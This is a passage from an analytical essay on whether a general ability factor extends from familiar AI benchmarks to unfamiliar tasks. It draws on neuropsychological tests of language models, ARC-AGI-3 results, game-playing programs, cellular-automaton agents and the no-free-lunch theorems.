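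In a deep world, the positive manifold should extend to tasks that no developer has thought about. In a contingent world, it should extend only to tasks that developers work on, and scores on goals that nobody funds might correlate only weakly. The choice of tasks would then affect the models as well as the tests, because developers train for the same kinds of task that benchmark designers choose.

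Epoch proposes testing this by checking whether scores on an unusual benchmark, with questions the models have not seen in training, correlate with the general factor. But people outside the laboratories don't know what the models trained on, so they can't be sure what is unusual for the models. A task that seems strange to us may be common in the training data. This is a problem for neuropsychological tests written for human patients, and perhaps less of one for the wordless puzzles of ARC-AGI-3.

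## Language models on unfamiliar and wordless tasks

To test whether the benchmark factor extends to unusual tasks, researchers need scores from the same models on both usual and unusual tasks. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) collected such scores in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. They first analysed 10 standard benchmarks across 156 models and found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variance, with loadings from 0.77 to 0.94. Multiplying the loadings in pairs gives an average correlation between benchmarks of about 0.75, close to the 0.73 that Ilić and Gignac found with older models.

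They then adapted three tests that psychologists use on people, and gave them to ten recent models:

- **Raven's matrices.** A three-by-three grid of patterns has its last cell missing, and the model has to work out what belongs there. One version uses pictures and another uses strings of characters.
- **Spatial working memory.** A token is in one of several boxes. When the model finds it, it moves to a box that hasn't held it before. The model loses marks for opening boxes that it could have ruled out.
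- **Wisconsin Card Sorting Test.** The model matches cards by colour, shape or number, and learns only whether each match was right. The rule changes without warning.

A language model keeps no memory of its own between turns, so the researchers included the history of earlier moves each time.

### One factor, with an exception

A model's average score on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with its average on 11 standard benchmarks, the original ten plus one that uses images. With only ten models, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.50 to 0.97. The general factor therefore seems to extend to these tests as a group. However, the average for the three tests included text versions of each, which are closer to ordinary benchmarks than the picture versions are.

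The picture version of Raven's matrices correlated with the benchmark average at only 0.09, which is surprising for a test that Raven designed to measure part of Spearman's *g*. The confidence interval is wide, from −0.57 to 0.68, but noise in the scores probably doesn't explain the low correlation. Each model answered 140 puzzles, and from the published results we estimate a reliability of about 0.93. Three of the ten models scored between 10% and 13%, about what guessing among eight options would give. The best model, Qwen3-VL-235B, scored 49%, compared with 28% for GPT-5 and an average of 81% for people.

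Poor vision could explain this. If some models can't make out the shapes, the test measures their vision more than their reasoning. Haznitrama and colleagues found cases where models described features that weren't in the picture, but also cases where models missed a simple rule and invented a complicated one.

The same picture test correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. This is weak evidence for a separate ability for abstract patterns that standard benchmarks miss, because only six of the models had ARC-AGI-2 scores. Without Gemini 3 Pro, which was far ahead of the rest, the correlation falls to about 0.65. Across all ten models, the picture matrices correlated with the picture version of the memory test at about 0.3 for the easy memory test and 0.4 for the hard one, so there isn't much sign of a strong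 factor for wordless tasks either.

One exception like this would barely lower the general factor's share of the variance. Adding an eleventh benchmark that correlated at 0.08 with each of the other ten would reduce that share only from 75% to 68%. The share can therefore be high even when some tasks lie almost entirely outside the factor, and we could find those tasks only by checking the separate correlations.

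### Lower scores and weaker correlations

Haznitrama and colleagues also found that models' average scores were lower on pictures than on text in all three tests. On the hard memory test, GPT-5 scored 0.63 with pictures alone and 0.99 when the researchers added text that contained no new information. People, by contrast, did equally well on the memory test in either form and found the text matrices much harder than the picture ones.

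These findings show how well models do, but not whether the correlations between tasks are weaker. Four invented models illustrate the difference.

| Model | Familiar task | Strange task A | Strange task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90 | 50 | 60 |
| Second | 80 | 40 | 90 |
| Third | 70 | 30 | 70 |
| Fourth | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Average | 75 | 35 | 75 |
| Correlation with the familiar task | – | 1.0 | −0.4 |

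On task A, the average drops by 40 points and the correlation is perfect, while on task B the average stays the same and the correlation is negative.

We can make the point more general by supposing that practice on familiar kinds of task is part of what standard benchmarks measure:

1. A model's score on a familiar task is a + p + e, where a is general skill, p is the benefit of practice and e is specific to the task. The three are independent, with variances A, P and E.
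2. On an unfamiliar task, p drops out.
3. Two familiar tasks correlate at (A + P)/(A + P + E).
4. Two unfamiliar tasks correlate at A/(A + E).
5. A familiar and an unfamiliar task correlate at A/√((A + P + E)(A + E)).

If A is 0.3, P is 0.45 and E is 0.25, these correlations are 0.75, 0.55 and 0.40. If practice helps every model equally, P is zero and all three formulas give the same figure. The average score still falls on unfamiliar tasks, because every model loses the same benefit. The drop in scores therefore depends on the average benefit of practice, and the drop in correlations depends on how much that benefit varies between models.

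### Rare ciphers and unusual number bases

Much of the early evidence that language models struggle with unfamiliar tasks came from two 2023 papers that each altered a common task to make it rare. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy et al.) used shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13, which is common on internet forums, turns "hello" into "uryyb", while a shift of 2, which is rare, turns it into "jgnnq". Decoding takes the same steps for both, but the two models tested were significantly better at the common shift.

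Frequency didn't fully explain GPT-4's results. The model did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, although 13 was by far the most common in the large collection of web text the researchers checked. They suggest that GPT-4 may have been trained on a different mix of documents, including more explanations of how ciphers work. The same uncertainty about training data affects Epoch's proposal to use unusual benchmarks.

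Wu and colleagues, in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), altered arithmetic, among other tasks, by asking models to add two-digit numbers in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16 as well as base 10. In base 9, for example, digits carry at nine instead of ten, so 35 + 48 makes 84 instead of 83. To check that a model understood the notation, they also asked it for the next number after a given one in each base. Bases 8 and 16 are fairly common in computing, while 9 and 11 are rare, so the researchers could separate the effect of rarity from that of merely leaving base 10.

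*A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) summarises the results for GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2 on all 11 altered tasks. The models had some abstract skill, but often relied on narrow procedures that did not transfer well.

Both papers measured average scores, and neither compared enough models to estimate correlations. If GPT-4 was the best of three models on both the ordinary and the altered version, the general factor could have been just as strong on the altered tasks. The models also date from 2023, before developers trained models to reason at length before answering, so the gaps may no longer be as large.

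### Games without words or instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a more recent attempt to find tasks that models have not practised, a set of 135 small video games. Each game uses a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, with no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The player has a few keys, and in some games can also click on a cell. The instructions tell the model to win, but it has to find out by experiment what counts as winning and what the keys do. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

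The designers wanted the games to depend only on basic knowledge of objects, shapes, simple physics and things that pursue goals. They also wanted the games to differ from one another, and treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as the two separate solutions combined. In Thomson's terms, they were trying to avoid games that share too many bonds. This could weaken the correlations between games, though the basic knowledge that all the games need would strengthen them.

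Ten people tried each game, and the designers considered only games that at least two of them finished at the first attempt. When too few people finished a game, the designers sent it back for changes. The claim that people can solve every game means that each game met this threshold, and doesn't imply that any one person can solve all 135.

This rule makes ARC-AGI-3 a narrower sample of tasks than its strange appearance suggests. The games are new, but they are puzzles that some untrained people can solve within half an hour. The designers also say the series aims to measure the "residual gap" between people and AI. A low score by AI models therefore shows that the gap exists, but not how common it is among possible tasks.

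### From 0.50% to 62.7%

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. Scores depend on how many actions a model takes. For each level, the scoring divides the number of actions a fairly efficient person took by the number the model took and squares the result, so a model that takes twice as many actions gets 25%. The test stops a model after about five times the typical human number of actions, so even the slowest success earns roughly 4%. A total of 0.50% therefore means that Opus 4.6 left most levels unfinished.

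Scores then rose quickly. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with the standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. With a different harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, Astra scored 99.9%. ARC Prize also reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

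Low scores on these games were therefore a poor guide both to what models would do six months later and to why they had failed. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five text games that imitate the logic of public ARC-AGI-3 games but use short strings instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on ARC-AGI-3, cleared every level of all five without knowing the rules in advance. This suggests that the visual format caused much of the difficulty. But the comparison is loose, because the public games are easier than those used for the official scores, and some of the spatial logic could not be put into text.

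*ARC-AGI-3* disagrees about the format. It argues that perception did not limit Opus 4.6, because the model went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game when given a harness from Duke University. But the harness let the model run its own code on earlier frames, which may have made up for poor perception. On another game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% with or without the harness, so perception may not have been the only obstacle.

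### What the games show about correlations

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper measured only average scores, and the scores at launch were too low to support a correlation with other benchmarks anyway. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported first results of 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.26% for GPT-5.4, 0.25% for Opus 4.6 and zero for Grok 4.20. In the April version of the paper, Opus 4.6 moved from third place to first. When every model scores close to zero, tiny changes can reorder them, so a low correlation would mean little.

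Now that scores are spread out, the correlation across models of all release dates is probably high. But as with standard benchmarks, differences in release date could account for much of it.

Models of the same date are hard to compare because their ranking can depend on the harness. On the official ARC-AGI-3 harness, Opus 5 scored 30.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Sol scored 38.3% when OpenAI used its own settings, which keep the model's reasoning between moves. The title of OpenAI's account, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), describes a tripling, but 38.3% is nearly five times 7.8%, so the two figures may come from different sets of games. Even so, a researcher could get quite different correlations with a general index by choosing a different harness.

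The most relevant evidence on correlations comes from a second set of puzzle games, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark Witness. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, a statistical tie with Kimi K3 and Fable 5 according to The Decoder. On ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, Opus 5 had scored 30.2% against around 20% for Anthropic's Fable-class models. It also improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 did well on a Witness game with common mechanics, stating the hidden rules before its first move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way.

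Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though he can't tell what data Anthropic used. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public, so such training was possible. Something similar may have happened with the earlier puzzles. When ARC Prize gave grids of numbers from ARC-AGI-2 to Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's colour for each number, though the prompt hadn't mentioned those colours.

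In our formula, training on puzzle games would make them familiar tasks. Their correlation with standard benchmarks could then rise if the same laboratories train models for both, even if the models' general skill had not changed. A researcher who wants to know how far the factor extends would therefore have to test many models from the same period on games that the models' developers have never seen.

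## Simple agents on new video games and on every cellular automaton rule

People who enter the General Video Game AI competition submit a program without knowing which games it will have to play. These programs are much simpler than language models. The 2015 entries all competed that year, so a long span of release dates can't explain why their scores correlate. Hernández-Orallo calculated these correlations, then did the same in an artificial world where he generated the programs at random and used every possible rule.

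### Twenty-three programs and 245 game levels

The 49 games were small and two-dimensional, and included puzzles, shooters and arcade classics. The software gave the programs a description of the state of the game, so they didn't have to interpret images. It also gave them a simulator for trying out moves before making one. Some of the best entries used Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many partly random sequences of moves and favours those that turn out well.

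Each of the 23 programs attempted all five levels of every game five times, for a total of 28,175 attempts. Hernández-Orallo treated each level as a separate task, giving 245 tasks, and scored a program on each task by the proportion of its five attempts that it won.

The average correlation between tasks was 0.106, and 58% of the 29,890 correlations were positive. The correlations between Ilić and Gignac's language model benchmarks averaged 0.73, and none were negative. Two levels of the same game presumably have a lot in common, but only 490 of the pairs are of this kind, so they contribute at most 0.016 to the average.

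A single factor explained 22% of the variance. We estimate that unrelated scores for 23 programs would give about 8% by chance, so there is some common pattern. By our formula, an average correlation of 0.106 implies a share of at least 11%. The actual share is twice that, which suggests that the correlations are very uneven, as they would be if the games fell into groups that suit different programs. *Shallow decision-making analysis in General Video Game Playing* (2018) describes four such groups: easy games, hard games, games that tree search plays well, and games that only a specific set of programs can win. *General Video Game AI* (2018) reports that most improvements to the algorithms help with only some of the games.

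### How much of the weakness is noise

The average correlation is imprecise because there are only 23 programs. Treating them as a random sample of game-playing programs gives a rough 95% confidence interval of 0.06 to 0.22. The small sample doesn't bias the average, but two other features of the data lower it.

One is luck. Five attempts, each won or lost, give a crude estimate of how good a program is at a level. Suppose the programs' true chances of winning average 30%, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points:

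1. The variance of the true chances is 0.3² = 0.09.
2. Luck adds a variance of (0.3 × 0.7 − 0.09)/5 = 0.024.
3. The reliability of the scores is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.024), or 0.79.
4. Dividing 0.106 by 0.79 corrects the average correlation to 0.13.

If the standard deviation were only 15 points, the reliability would be 0.375 and the corrected correlation 0.28. Luck could therefore make a moderate correlation look small, but probably not one as high as those between language benchmarks.

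The other feature is noise that Hernández-Orallo added. On some levels no program ever won, which leaves their correlations undefined, so he added a tiny random number to every result. This makes almost no difference on most levels. But on a level that no program won, the random numbers are the only variation. Their small size doesn't matter, because he rescaled every task to the same variance and correlations ignore scale anyway. The expected correlation between such a level and every other level is therefore zero.

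*Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) reanalysed the same data, and we can use it to estimate how much these levels matter. It counted a program as successful on a level if the program won at least as often as it lost, and removed the 91 levels where all the programs had the same result, leaving 154. Some of the 91 may have had an occasional winner, so 91 is probably an upper limit on the number of levels with nothing but noise. If all 91 were noise, only 39% of the pairs of levels would be free of it, and the average correlation among those pairs would be 0.106/0.39, or 0.27.

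That is similar to the 0.29 that Carroll reported for human mental tests, so the difference between these programs and people may be much smaller than 0.106 suggests. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo also estimated a single ability for each program. Success rose with this ability on 148 of the 154 levels and fell on the other six. If the levels had nothing in common, we would expect it to rise on only about half of them. Twenty-three programs are very few for such a model, but the result suggests a weak positive manifold with some exceptions.

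### Winning and scoring points

A later study by Stephenson, Levine and colleagues (2018), *A Continuous Information Gain Measure to Find the Most Discriminatory Problems*, had far less noise. It recorded almost four million plays by 27 programs on 108 games from the same platform, or about 1,369 plays for each program on each game. The win rates on most games were still not highly correlated, so luck is not the main reason why the correlations are low. The main exceptions were three groups consisting mostly of puzzles, which need long-term planning.

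These games also award points during play, and when Stephenson and colleagues used points instead of wins, most of the correlations were positive. They explain that designers usually give points for making progress, so good states of the game have high scores. But some games give points only near the end, and scores on these had strong negative correlations with scores on all the others. This may be because a program that selects moves for immediate points does well when those points lead towards the goal and badly when they don't.

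Both analyses used the same programs and games and differed only in the measure of success. We count that measure as part of the task, so choosing between wins and points is also a way of choosing tasks. The general factor was much stronger when success was measured by points than by wins.

Stephenson and colleagues also found that they could make nearly every program come first by choosing the right set of games, so hardly any program was worse than another on every game. A competition's choice of games can therefore determine its winner. There could still have been a positive manifold, because even when tasks correlate at 0.5, a mediocre program will be the best at a few of them. The researchers add that the hundred or so games on the platform might be an extremely biased sample of possible games.

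The programs' low ability is another possible reason for the weak factor. Hernández-Orallo had set out to test whether the general factor is weaker among more able programs, as Spearman had found among more able people. He ranked the programs by average score and compared overlapping groups, but found no clear trend. The five best programs on the 53 hardest tasks had an average correlation of about 0.13, slightly above the figure for the whole set. He tentatively suggests that the factor may grow stronger as programs become more able, provided that the tasks are hard enough for them, but five programs are too few to test this.

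### A world with 256 rules

People designed the video games and wrote the programs. In his other experiment, Hernández-Orallo used a world so simple that the experiment could include every possible rule for how it changes. He had introduced this world in *Complexity distribution of agent policies* (Hernández-Orallo, 2013).

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each containing a 0 or a 1, which all change at the same time. A cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are eight patterns that three cells can form, and a rule gives the next value of the middle cell for each. For example:

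| Three neighbouring cells | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next value of the middle cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

This rule turns the row 01100 into 01101 if the row's two ends are joined. With two possible outputs for each of the eight patterns, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Each rule is numbered by its bottom row read as a binary number, which is 109 for this one. Some rules leave an agent almost nothing to do, such as rule 0, which turns every cell to 0, and rule 255, which turns every cell to 1.

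Hernández-Orallo used a ring of 21 cells and put an agent, a short program, on one of them. Each step has four parts:

1. The agent observes the cells to its left and right.
2. It moves one cell left or right, or stays where it is. It then leaves its cell alone, flips it, writes a 0 or writes a 1.
3. The rule updates the whole ring.
4. The agent receives a reward for the 1s around it.

Each 1 in an adjacent cell adds 1/4 to the reward, each 1 two cells away adds 1/8, each 1 three cells away adds 1/16, and so on. The agent's own cell doesn't count. If both adjacent cells contain a 1 and all the others contain a 0, the reward is 0.5. The maximum is just under 1. So an agent can do well by writing 1s and moving on, as long as the rule doesn't erase them.

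He made 400 agents, each a random string of 1 to 20 instructions. Two of the six possible instructions move back and forth through the agent's memory of what it has observed. The other four determine its next action, either by using a remembered 0 or 1 or by moving to the next option in a list. The options for the agent's cell are, in order, leave, flip, write 0 and write 1, so an agent made of three "next option" instructions always writes a 1. With one more instruction, it would move steadily to the right and write a 1 on every cell.

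Each agent spent 100 steps in a world governed by each of the 256 rules, starting from a random row. Its score for a rule was its average reward. The average correlation between rules was 0.125, and one factor explained 16% of the variance. *Is Spearman’s Law of Diminishing Returns (SLODR) Meaningful for Artificial Agents?* (Hernández-Orallo, 2016) had started every run from the same row of alternating 0s and 1s and found an average correlation of 0.146. Both papers report that 29,612 of the 32,640 correlations were positive, or 91%. Different starting rows are unlikely to produce exactly the same count, so the later paper may have repeated the earlier figure.

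So the scores formed a weak positive manifold even though the agents were random and nobody had picked the rules. Hernández-Orallo's explanation is that the reward was the same under every rule. Agents that tend to write 1s do well under many rules, and agents that tend to write 0s do badly. He had removed human choice from the rules but not from the goal, and sharing one goal was enough to make the scores correlate.

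### What happened when he reversed the goal

To test this explanation, he ran a version in which the goal in half of the tasks was to be surrounded by 0s. The average correlation fell to 0.004 and the factor's share to 1%.

We can explain the fall in the correlation by separating two parts of an agent's score. This decomposition is our own and doesn't come from Hernández-Orallo:

score = A + sB

A is goal-directed skill and B is a fixed tendency, in this case to fill the surroundings with 1s. The sign s is +1 when 1s earn the reward and −1 when 0s do. An agent's A is the average of its scores under the two rewards, and its B is half the difference between them. Four invented agents show how this works.

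| Agent | Score when 1s earn the reward | Score when 0s earn the reward | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always writes 1s | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Always writes 0s | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Leaves every cell alone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Writes whatever earns the reward | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

On two tasks that both reward 1s, the agent that always writes 1s looks as good as the one that responds to the goal.

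Now suppose that A and B are uncorrelated across agents, and leave out anything specific to a single task. For k tasks:

1. The covariance between tasks i and j is Var A + sᵢsⱼ Var B, because A contributes to both scores in the same direction, while B does so only if the two goals match.
2. If all the tasks have the same goal, sᵢsⱼ is always 1. The average covariance is then Var A + Var B.
3. If half the tasks have the reversed goal, the signs add up to zero, and the average of sᵢsⱼ over all pairs of different tasks is −1/(k − 1).
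4. The average covariance is then Var A − Var B/(k − 1). With 256 tasks, this is almost exactly Var A.

If we rescale every task to a variance of 1 and assume that the two versions of the experiment had the same A and B, then Var A + Var B is 0.125 and Var A − Var B/255 is 0.004. Var A is therefore about 0.004 and Var B about 0.121. On these assumptions, the fixed tendency accounts for about 97% of what the tasks had in common.

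The remaining 0.004 is tiny but probably not zero. If all the scores were unrelated, the variance of the agents' average scores would be 1/256, or about 0.0039. Hernández-Orallo reports 0.0079, about twice as much, and chance would rarely raise it by even a fifth. The excess could be a trace of goal-directed skill.

### The other changes

The assumption that A and B stayed the same is doubtful, because Hernández-Orallo also changed the agents. He used 256 instead of 400, which makes little difference to an average correlation. More importantly, he let them see their rewards by adding one more bit to their memory at each step, set to 1 if the previous reward had been above 0.25 and 0 otherwise.

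The original agents had no information about their goal. Each would have behaved the same way if 0s had earned the reward, so everything it did was a fixed tendency. Reversing a task for such an agent turns a good score into an equally bad one, so the average of the two scores is always the same. A is therefore identical for all the original agents, and all of the 0.125 came from B. Hernández-Orallo let the new agents see their rewards because, he points out, they would otherwise all have scored equally on average, a kind of no-free-lunch result.

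Only two of the four possible combinations were part of the experiment:

| | Same goal in every task | Goal reversed for half |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can't see rewards | 0.125 | About 0 by our formula |
| Agents can see rewards | Not run | 0.004 |

The missing combination would show how strong the new agents' fixed tendencies were. Those tendencies may well have been weaker, because the extra 0 or 1 went at the end of the memory, where an agent starts reading. An agent that used to respond to the cell on its right might now respond to its last reward. Without this comparison, we can't tell how much of the fall is due to the reversed goal and how much to the changed agents.

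The decomposition also doesn't explain why the factor's share fell from 16% to 1%. Reversing whole tasks should leave the share unchanged, as it did with the arithmetic test in the first section. The factor would be equally strong, with positive weights for one goal and negative weights for the other.

The most likely explanation is that the reward was reversed for half of the trials rather than half of the tasks. The paper is inconsistent on this, with "tasks" in the text and "trials" in the captions. Hernández-Orallo's 2016 paper also has "half of the times" in the text. If a trial is one agent's run on one task, then under the same rule some agents were rewarded for being surrounded by 1s and others for being surrounded by 0s. The effect of B would change sign at random from run to run and so act like noise. Every correlation would be close to zero, not just their average, and the factor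 would disappear. A share of 1% is about what 256 agents with unrelated scores would give.

This reading would also make the experiment a less sensitive test of skill. The 2016 paper describes the reversal as changing the sign of the reward, which would turn 0.5 into −0.5. If agents usually earn about 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.15, their scores have a variance of 0.0225. Randomly changing the sign of half the scores adds a variance of about 0.25, eleven times as much. Any correlation due to skill would shrink to about a twelfth of its size, so a correlation of 0.004 could conceal one of about 0.05. Hernández-Orallo reports that the scores had more separate peaks after the change, as one would expect if half of them had become negative, but we can't be sure that this is what he did.

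### Random agents and only two goals

Random agents would have had very little skill even with a cleaner design. We estimate that about a tenth of them contain neither of the instructions that use memory, so they can't respond to anything they observe. The rest can respond to their rewards, but a random program is as likely to respond unhelpfully as helpfully. Hernández-Orallo notes that a short program could repeat an action after a good reward and change it after a bad one, but few random programs would do this. Agents also received poor information. In a random row of 0s and 1s, about seven rewards in eight would be above 0.25 when 1s earn the reward, so an agent would usually see a 1 however well it was doing.

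We should therefore expect Var A to be low in this population, and we can infer little from that about people or advanced AI systems. If agents differed widely in their ability to pursue whatever goal they had, the same formula would give a high average correlation even with half the goals reversed. Testing whether they do would require competent agents with many goals.

The experiment's only two goals were exact opposites, but most pairs of goals are neither identical nor opposite. For example, an agent that wants the ring to alternate between 0s and 1s would gain little from a tendency to write 0s or a tendency to write 1s. To allow for such goals, we can replace sᵢsⱼ with a number between −1 and 1 that measures how much a tendency that helps with one goal helps or hurts with the other. The average covariance is then Var A plus the product of Var B and the average of these numbers.

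A fixed tendency therefore contributes to the positive manifold whenever the chosen goals have similar requirements on average, even if some conflict. If nine tenths of a large set of tasks reward 1s and the rest reward 0s, the formula used for Thomson's bonds gives an average of (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64. Nearly two thirds of the effect of B would therefore remain. Ordinary batteries are probably even more one-sided, because they almost never ask for wrong answers.

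## Every possible objective, weighted equally or by simplicity

Hernández-Orallo's artificial world included every possible rule but only two objectives, whereas the no-free-lunch theorems cover every possible objective. If all objectives are equally likely, no method of pursuing them beats any other on average, which rules out a positive manifold across the full set. How much this matters for ordinary tests depends on whether all objectives deserve equal weight.

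### What the theorems assume

*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) shows that all search algorithms perform equally well when their results are averaged over every possible objective. Each algorithm searches a finite set of points, and an objective gives each point a value from a finite list. The algorithm knows nothing about the objective in advance. It tries a point, learns its value, and uses everything it has learned to choose the next point, never trying the same one twice. The result holds for any measure of success that depends only on the values found, such as the best value in ten tries. On average, random search does as well as an algorithm that always moves towards better values, and so does one that always moves towards worse values.

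A case with three points, each worth 0 or 1, shows why. There are eight possible objectives:

1. Whichever point the algorithm tries first, four of the objectives give it a 1 and four give it a 0.
2. Suppose the algorithm finds a 1. Of the four objectives that are still possible, two give a 1 at the next point and two give a 0, whichever point it chooses.
3. The last point splits the remaining objectives in the same way. Each of the eight possible sequences of values therefore occurs under exactly one objective, whatever order the algorithm uses.

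The values found so far are no guide to the rest, so a clever search order has nothing to exploit.

Wolpert (1996) proved a similar result for prediction in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. A learner sees some answers and is scored only on its predictions of the others. Loosely speaking, for any two learners, each makes fewer errors than the other under the same number of possible truths. One of his examples is cross-validation, in which a researcher holds back some of the data and picks the method that predicts it best. Picking the method that predicts it worst does equally well over all possible truths.

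Wolpert notes that the prediction result fails for squared errors, because some learners then do better whatever the weighting. For example, if the answer is 0 or 1, always predicting 0.5 gives a squared error of 0.25, while always predicting 0 or always predicting 1 gives an average of 0.5 across the two answers.

The no-free-lunch result for search also holds for some smaller sets of objectives. Igel and Toussaint report in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all algorithms do equally well on average over a set of equally likely objectives exactly when shuffling the values among the points always produces an objective in the set. Suppose that one of three points has a prize. If the prize is equally likely to be at any of them, every search order takes two tries on average. If it is equally likely to be at either of the first two but never at the third, trying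 the third point last takes 1.5 tries on average, and trying it first takes 2.5. Igel and Toussaint add that classes of practical problems are unlikely to meet this condition. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* finds that, apart from a few extreme cases, there is no such theorem for objectives defined on the real numbers.

### Why the average correlation can't be positive

If every agent has the same average score over all n objectives, every agent also has the same total, so our earlier result for fixed totals applies. When the objectives have equal variances, the average correlation between pairs of the n objectives is −1/(n − 1), which is negative.

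The smallest interesting example has two unseen yes/no questions. There are four possible pairs of correct answers, and we treat each pair as a task. There are also four predictors, each of which gives the same pair of answers on every task. The table shows how many answers each predictor gets right.

| Predictor's answers | Truth: yes, yes | Truth: yes, no | Truth: no, yes | Truth: no, no | Total |
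|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Yes, no | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| No, yes | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| No, no | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Two of the six pairs of tasks have opposite answers. They correlate at −1, because every answer that is right on one task is wrong on the other. The other four pairs share one answer and differ on the other, so they correlate at 0. The average of the six correlations is −1/3, which matches the formula.

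For yes/no questions, we can drop the requirement of equal variances. Every possible set of correct answers has an opposite, and a predictor's scores on the two add up to the number of questions. If task A correlates with task B at r, it correlates with the opposite of B at −r. These correlations cancel across the whole set, leaving only the −1 between each task and its opposite. The average correlation is therefore −1/(n − 1), where n is the number of tasks, for any group of predictors whose scores vary on every task. With ten questions there are 1,024 tasks, so the average is about −0.001.

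This application to correlations is our own. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, warns that the theorems do not concern the "covariational" behaviour of algorithms, meaning how two algorithms perform relative to each other on each separate objective. One algorithm could beat another by three points on one objective and lose to it by one point on each of three others, and the theorems would allow this because the totals are equal. Similarly, the theorems fix the average covariance between objectives but not the individual correlations, so the choice of tasks can make a large difference.

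### A positive manifold made by selection alone

Suppose there are n yes/no questions and the population contains every possible predictor once. Across all truths, each predictor gets exactly half its answers right on average, so none is better overall. The correlation between two tasks then depends only on H, the number of questions on which their right answers differ:

1. Half the predictors get any given question right, so each question contributes a variance of 1/4. The predictors' answers to different questions are unrelated, so a task's total variance is n/4.
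2. A question with the same right answer in both tasks adds 1/4 to their covariance, because a predictor gets it right in both or in neither.
3. A question with opposite right answers subtracts 1/4, because a predictor who gets it right in one task gets it wrong in the other.
4. The covariance is therefore (n − H)/4 − H/4, or (n − 2H)/4. Dividing by the variance, n/4, gives a correlation of 1 − 2H/n.

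Now suppose there are ten questions and a template in which every right answer is "yes". Each of five tasks reverses a different pair of the template's answers, so the first task has "no" for questions 1 and 2, the second has "no" for questions 3 and 4, and so on. Any two of these tasks differ on four questions, so they correlate at 1 − 8/10, or 0.2. All ten correlations are positive, and by the formula in the first section, the first-factor share is (1 + 4 × 0.2)/5, or 36%. With unrelated tasks, it would be 20%.

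The general factor in this battery measures how closely a predictor follows the template. A predictor that always answers "yes" gets eight out of ten on each of the five tasks, and one that always answers "no" gets two out of ten. A researcher who gave them only this battery would conclude that the first predictor is much more able. A researcher who started from a template of "no" answers would find an equally strong general factor and rank the predictors in the opposite order.

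The five tasks are an unusual selection. Two tasks picked at random from the 1,024 have about a 38% chance of correlating positively and the same chance of correlating negatively. Otherwise their correlation is zero. But the selection doesn't have to be very strict to produce positive correlations. If a task designer keeps each answer in the template with a probability of 0.8, two tasks correlate at (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36 on average, by the formula we used for Thomson's bonds.

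Selection alone can therefore create a positive manifold, but that does not mean it created the one in IQ tests. These predictors can't learn, whereas people can read the instructions and adjust their answers. A real battery would also need an equivalent of the template. One candidate is the expectation that patterns continue in the simplest way, which helps with number series, matrices and many other puzzles. A battery in which patterns usually broke at the last step would penalise that expectation, at least until people noticed. An agent that knows its goal in advance can also avoid some of these mistakes.

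### Most objectives have no pattern

*When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) gives a common objection to applying the theorems, which is that the enormous set of all objectives includes many "unnatural" functions that would never come up in a real problem.

There are 2ⁿ possible lists of n yes/no answers, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are at least eleven bits shorter than the list. So fewer than one list in 1,000 has a pattern that would shorten its description by that much. With a thousand questions, nearly every possible list of answers looks like a thousand coin tosses. Nobody could do well on such a task except by luck, so a low correlation between two of these tasks tells us little about intelligence.

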